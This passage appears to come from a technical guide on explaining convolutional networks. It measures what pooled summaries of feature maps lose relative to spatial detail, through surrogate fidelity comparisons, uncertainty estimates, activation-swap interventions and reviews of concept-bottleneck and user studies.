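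De Santis and colleagues cite promising results from sparse autoencoders on vision models, including their own 2026 paper on classifiers that predict through concepts. They note that such methods often miss a concept that matters for the task, which is a reason to keep training CAVs for concepts the analyst already suspects. They expect concept maps to be less reliable for transformers because attention can carry evidence from one patch to another. In a preliminary experiment, Nicolson and colleagues found that TCAV scores in a transformer did depend on position, but varied much less between left and right than in a ResNet-50.

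## Measuring what a summary cost and choosing one

Filter names, rules, heatmaps and CAVs can all use either pooled values or some record of position, and keeping position usually takes more data, computation or reading time. An analyst therefore needs to know how much a pooled summary has lost in a particular network. To measure that loss, the analyst has to change the summary and keep everything else the same. The accuracy gap between a surrogate and its network isn't enough, because it can have other causes. ERIC's rules fell up to 21 points short of the network's accuracy, but thresholding, the short tree and the replaced layers could all have contributed.

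### Four versions of the same maps

The comparison uses one layer, one set of images and one kind of surrogate. The analyst fits the surrogate four times, to four versions of the activations:

| Version | Contents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | The mean of each map | All variation across the map |
| Sorted | Each map's values, from largest to smallest | Position, arrangement and co-location |
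| Shuffled | Whole position vectors, in a new random order for each image | Position and arrangement |
| Full | The original maps | Nothing |

Each version can be calculated from the one below it in the table. With enough data and a flexible enough surrogate, fidelity should therefore rise or stay level from top to bottom, and each rise measures the value of one kind of detail.

Images 1 and 2 of the running example are identical after pooling but not after sorting. The red striped triangle and the scene with a red square and a striped circle are identical after sorting, but their position vectors differ even when shuffled. Only the full maps distinguish image 1 from a copy with its 8 in the opposite corner.

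Here is an invented example for an intermediate layer of a street-scene classifier, with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images:

| Version | Training fidelity | Test fidelity | Gain on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 80% | 78% | |
| Sorted | 87% | 84% | 6 points |
| Shuffled | 95% | 91% | 7 points |
| Full | 99% | 92% | 1 point |

The pooled surrogate disagrees with the network on 22% of the test images. Of those 22 percentage points, 6 come from losing the spread of values within each map, such as the height and number of peaks. Another 7 come from losing co-location, and 1 comes from losing position and arrangement. The last 8 remain even when the surrogate uses the full maps, so they reflect the limits of the surrogate or its training data.

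Given these results, the analyst should record which filters are active together before adding any coordinates. The next step would be to give the actual rule learner a few such combinations and measure how much of the lost fidelity returns. The analyst should report the size of the rule set alongside that figure. Townsend and colleagues measure size as the total number of conditions, because a longer rule set takes longer to read and understand.

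### A surrogate that can use the extra detail

An ordinary decision tree can't make good use of the shuffled version, because shuffling puts a different place in the 17th position for every image. If a linear surrogate uses the same weights at every position, its average score depends only on the means, as with the dense readout, so it would show no gain from co-location even if the network relied on it. A drop in fidelity from one version to a richer one is a sign that the surrogate is inadequate or that there is too little data. The linear classifiers of Agrawal, Girshick and Malik had this problem with shuffled maps.

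A suitable surrogate applies one small network, $\phi$, to every position, averages the results and passes them to a second small network, $\rho$:

$$g(x) = \rho\Big(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p}\phi(a_p,\, i_p,\, j_p)\Big).$$

Here $a_p$ is the position vector at position $p$, which is in row $i_p$ and column $j_p$. Because $\phi$ acts before the averaging, it can multiply "red" by "striped" at each position, or multiply a response by its row number. This surrogate is too complicated to serve as an explanation, but it can measure what an explanation would lose.

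It also lets all four versions have the same number of inputs. In the pooled version, the analyst repeats the means at every position. In the sorted version, the vector at place $k$ contains each filter's $k$-th largest value. In the shuffled version, the analyst keeps the real vectors but assigns them random coordinates.

Equal input sizes don't make the versions equally easy to overfit, since the pooled one repeats the same few numbers 49 times. The analyst should therefore tune regularisation strength separately for each version on validation images, trying the same number of settings each time. In the invented example, the full maps have the largest drop from training to test, 7 points, so their 1-point gain may be an underestimate. Refitting on half the training images would help check this. If fidelity on the full maps is still rising quickly with more data, position may be worth more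 than the table shows.

Fidelity on the training images is not a reliable measure of any of this. *LIMEtree* (2020) fits trees to a network's behaviour on altered versions of a single image. A tree of unlimited depth reached perfect fidelity because it could create a separate leaf for every data point. That test covered all possible combinations of the image's segments, so there were no unseen cases. A set of photographs always leaves some cases unseen, and a tree that has memorised the training set may fail on them.

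A good first test of the comparison is to run it on the last maps of a network with GAP and a linear head. The means of those maps determine the output, so the pooled version should reach nearly 100% and the others should add nothing. If they do add something, the surrogate isn't using the means well enough.

### Images are the samples, not positions

Small gains need a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the full maps match the network on $b = 30$ test images where the shuffled ones fail, and fail on $c = 20$ where the shuffled ones match. With $n = 1{,}000$ images, the gain is 1 point, and its standard error is

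$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% range is about −0.4 to 2.4 points, so position may add nothing. If the corresponding counts for co-location are 100 and 30, its gain of 7 points has a range of 4.8 to 9.2. These ranges don't include variation from the randomness of training, so the analyst should also fit each version several times with different random seeds. If repeated fits of one version differ by a point, a 1-point gain from a single fit could be due to the seed alone.

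The calculation counts each image once, even when a method works on position vectors, as concept detectors and clustering often do. On a 7 by 7 grid, 1,000 images provide 49,000 position vectors, but vectors from the same image are not independent, because neighbouring receptive fields overlap and the whole image shows one scene, with one light source and one camera. Because of the overlap, Karjauv treats the vectors as independent only as a working assumption.

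A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much this matters. If each of $n$ images has $m$ positions, and the results at two positions in the same image have an average correlation of $r$, the effective number of samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 49,000 vectors are equivalent to 1,960 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the correlation is five times too small. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the effective number to about 8,400.

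Splitting the data by position causes a second error. A test vector may have neighbours from the same photograph in the training set, so a model can do well by recognising the scene. All positions of an image should go into the same part of the split, as should near-duplicates such as frames of one video or scans of one patient.

The same rule applies to resampling. You can get a range for any per-position result by drawing 1,000 images at random with replacement, including every position of each, recalculating the result, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the range. Comparisons between two representations should use the same drawn images for both.

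### Moving activations without changing the mean

The four-way comparison shows which details help to predict the network's output on real images. It doesn't show that the later layers use them, because the position of one filter's response may simply be correlated with something else that matters. An intervention can test this more directly. Unlike the permutation tests described earlier, which scramble a whole layer, it targets one filter at chosen positions:

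1. Choose a filter that appears in a rule or label, and an image in which it is active.
2. Swap its values between two regions with the same number of cells, such as the cells on a car and an equal number in the sky. Leave all other filters alone.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the change in the class score.
4. Repeat with randomly chosen regions, and with edits that raise or lower the mean by known amounts, to judge whether the change is large.

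A swap preserves every value in the map, so none of the five pooled summaries changes. Replacing a single 8 with eight 1s, which turns image 1 into image 2, preserves the mean but lowers the peak. The swap therefore tests whether the network responds to where the activation is, while the replacement tests whether it responds to how concentrated the activation is.

Suppose the score for "car" drops sharply when the "wheel" response moves into the sky. A rule that predicts the class from the mean alone gives the same answer before and after the move, so if the model's predicted class changes, the rule must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. This error might not matter on real photographs, where wheels are rarely in the sky. As with permutations, a small change is easier to interpret than a large one.

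Editing one region of a concept map may not show whether the model uses position. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) built a *concept bottleneck model*, which scores human concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Their model produces a map for each concept, and users can raise or lower part of a map. In one photograph, the model misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter. Raising "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" over the traffic lights corrected the error. But the model pools each map before it predicts the class. If that pooling is an average, adding the same amount to an equally large patch of sky would have had the same effect.

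### How published comparisons differ from this design

Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, come fairly close to comparing pooled vectors with position vectors. They froze a ResNet-34 and replaced its linear head with clusters. In the pooled version, an image gets the class of the cluster centre nearest to its pooled vector. In the per-position version, every position votes for the class of its nearest cluster. They tested both on STL10, which has ten kinds of object, and on CUB-200, which has 200 species of bird. The test accuracies, averaged over five runs, were:

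| Classifier | STL10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Clusters of pooled vectors | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Clusters of position vectors, last block | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Clusters of position vectors, last three blocks | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Boubekki and Clemmensen say that the third classifier matches the original network. This is fair for STL10, but on CUB-200 the classifier is 3.9 points worse. The gap doesn't mean that position vectors contain less information. The network ends in GAP and a linear head, so position vectors could at best equal the pooled ones. Voting then counts a position that barely supports a class as much as one that strongly supports it. Background positions also enter the clusters under the label of the whole image. The last row uses different layers as well, and all the figures measure accuracy, not fidelity.

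Benou and Riklin Raviv compare their bottleneck, which has concept maps, with an earlier one that doesn't. Both bottleneck layers have the same number of weights. The version with maps was more accurate on ImageNet (75.32% against 71.95%) and on photographs of places (46.73% against 43.68%). On CUB-200 the two were about equally accurate (74.35% with maps and 74.31% without).

Position can't explain these gains if the model averages its maps. The bottleneck is linear, so averaging before or after it gives the same result. Apart from any resizing of the maps, a model without maps could therefore use the same weights and make the same predictions. The gains must come from better weights. A likely reason is that CLIP scored each training image 49 times, with a red circle drawn at a different place each time, while the earlier model used one set of scores for the whole image.

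Other work varies the surrogate and keeps the representation fixed. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree for CNN* compares the fidelity of a linear model and a decision tree, and repeats its tests of tree depth on ten groups of classes. Repeating the tests is a good precaution because the value of position can differ greatly between classes. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of surrogate type, since the linear model took its weights directly from the network while the tree was trained on the network's predictions.

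### Coarse maps enlarged to image size

Like the class heatmaps described earlier, a map of a filter or concept looks more precise than it is when enlarged to the size of the image. On a 7 by 7 grid with cells 32 pixels apart, a peak can be up to 16 pixels off in each direction even if the highest cell is the right one. Treating the enlarged pixels as data would also repeat the sampling error described above on a much larger scale.

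Interpolating to a finer grid doesn't help. Benou and Riklin Raviv tried 9 by 9 concept maps on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, which has a 7 by 7 grid. Accuracy was 75.22%, compared with 75.32% for 7 by 7 maps.

The tolerance of a localisation test should be judged against the size of the grid cells. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measures how often a concept's peak falls within about 34 pixels of the matching body part. That distance spans four cells on the fine grid of the network it tests, but only about one on a ResNet-50. The share of peaks within range was 0.42 when the concept labels described whole species and 0.48 when they described individual photographs. The study concludes that high concept accuracy doesn't guarantee that the evidence comes from the right place. Overlap with an object is a flawed test of a heatmap, as explained earlier, but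 here it tests whether the concept's name is accurate. A "red beak" score that depends on the tail is misnamed, however the network uses it.

*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows a heatmap for "grey leg" that covers the whole body of a nuthatch in a photograph. A smooth outline around the bird might persuade a viewer that the network had found something precise, although the map doesn't separate the leg from the rest of the body.

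Shrinking an object mask to the map's grid is safer than enlarging the map to compare the two. Karjauv does this, but counting every cell that the object touches can make a small object look much larger. Storing the fraction of each cell that the object covers avoids this problem.

### Whether people understand the richer explanations

A more faithful explanation is of little use if readers can't follow it. A direct test is to ask them to predict what the network will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes such an experiment with time-series plots and a simulated AI. Participants see 20 examples with heatmaps and learn the AI's answer after each one. They then predict its answers for 20 more without feedback. Different groups see heatmaps that overlap the true evidence by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

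The same design would work for comparing pooled and spatial explanations. For the same images and network, one group could see "crowd filter active" and another "crowd filter active in the lower half". A third group with no explanation would show how well people can guess from the images alone.

Existing studies of image explanations mostly don't isolate the effect of showing where a concept appears. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) showed 58 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of example images matched it. People chose correctly 72.13% of the time with ConEx, 58.47% with an older method called ACE and 34.32% with another called MCD. Guessing would give 20%. So people can often connect a highlighted region to a concept. But the methods differ in how they find concepts, and ConEx starts from named attributes and cleanly outlined segments,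 which may be easier to recognise. None of the three conditions removed the location, so we don't know how much it helped.

The highlighted location can be the weak part of an explanation. In the user study for *LLEXICORP* (2025), which explains a CNN's predictions through highlighted concepts and written descriptions, participants agreed with the highlighted areas only 61% of the time. Among responses that accepted both the visual pattern and the highlighted area, 89% also called the explanation useful. This figure leaves out responses that rejected either one, so it doesn't measure how useful the maps were overall.

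People do seem to notice spatial relations when these matter to the task. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 people to rate a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each explanation was a set of five image snippets that supposedly showed what the AI had recognised. The average ratings, out of 100, were:

| Snippets compared with the photograph | Rating |
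|---|---|
| Same action, same relation to the tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action, same relation | 56.6 |
| Varied actions, same relation | 54.8 |
| Same action, varied relations | 39.9 |
| Only clothing or another surface feature in common | 31.9 |

Getting the relation wrong lowered ratings far more than getting the action wrong. When participants described the snippets in their own words, they mentioned the relation to the tracks in at least 87% of cases for every type except the last. A pooled rule such as "person and tracks" would leave out that relation. However, the ratings measure approval, not understanding, and the importance of the tracks was obvious in this task. Participants also rated harmless variation in the actions no higher than a consistent mistake, so they may not have recognised the variation as generalisation.

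A preference for local detail is even weaker evidence. In *Concepts in Motion* (2025), which explains video classifiers, eight raters gave 72 ratings. In 40 of these they preferred explanations that included concepts from a particular moment, in 17 they preferred purely global ones, and 15 were ties. The detail concerned time rather than position in an image, and people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them predict anything.

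### Choosing a representation

The right representation depends on the question and on what follows the layer. If GAP and a linear head come directly after the maps, any detail beyond the mean can describe the image but can't explain the score. If later layers can use position, the same detail may help explain the score, and the comparison and intervention above can test whether it does. The table lists the simplest option that can answer each question.

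| Question | Last maps before GAP and a linear head | Earlier maps, or a head that flattens them |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pattern present? | Mean to explain the score; maximum to find small detections | Maximum for small patterns, mean for broad ones |
| How many times does it occur? | Separate peaks, as a description only | Separate peaks |
| Where is it? | Coarse grid, or peaks with coordinates, as a description only | Coarse grid for regions, peaks with coordinates for exact cells |
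| Are two patterns in the same place? | Position vectors, as a description only | Position vectors, or products of the two maps taken before pooling |
| Is one pattern above or beside another? | Differences between peak coordinates, as a description only | Differences between peak coordinates |
| How much does each filter add to a class score? | Mean times class weight | Gradient times activation, summed over positions; exact only if a single linear layer follows |
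| Where is the evidence for a class? | Dense readout | HiResCAM; exact only if a single linear layer follows, otherwise check it by intervention |
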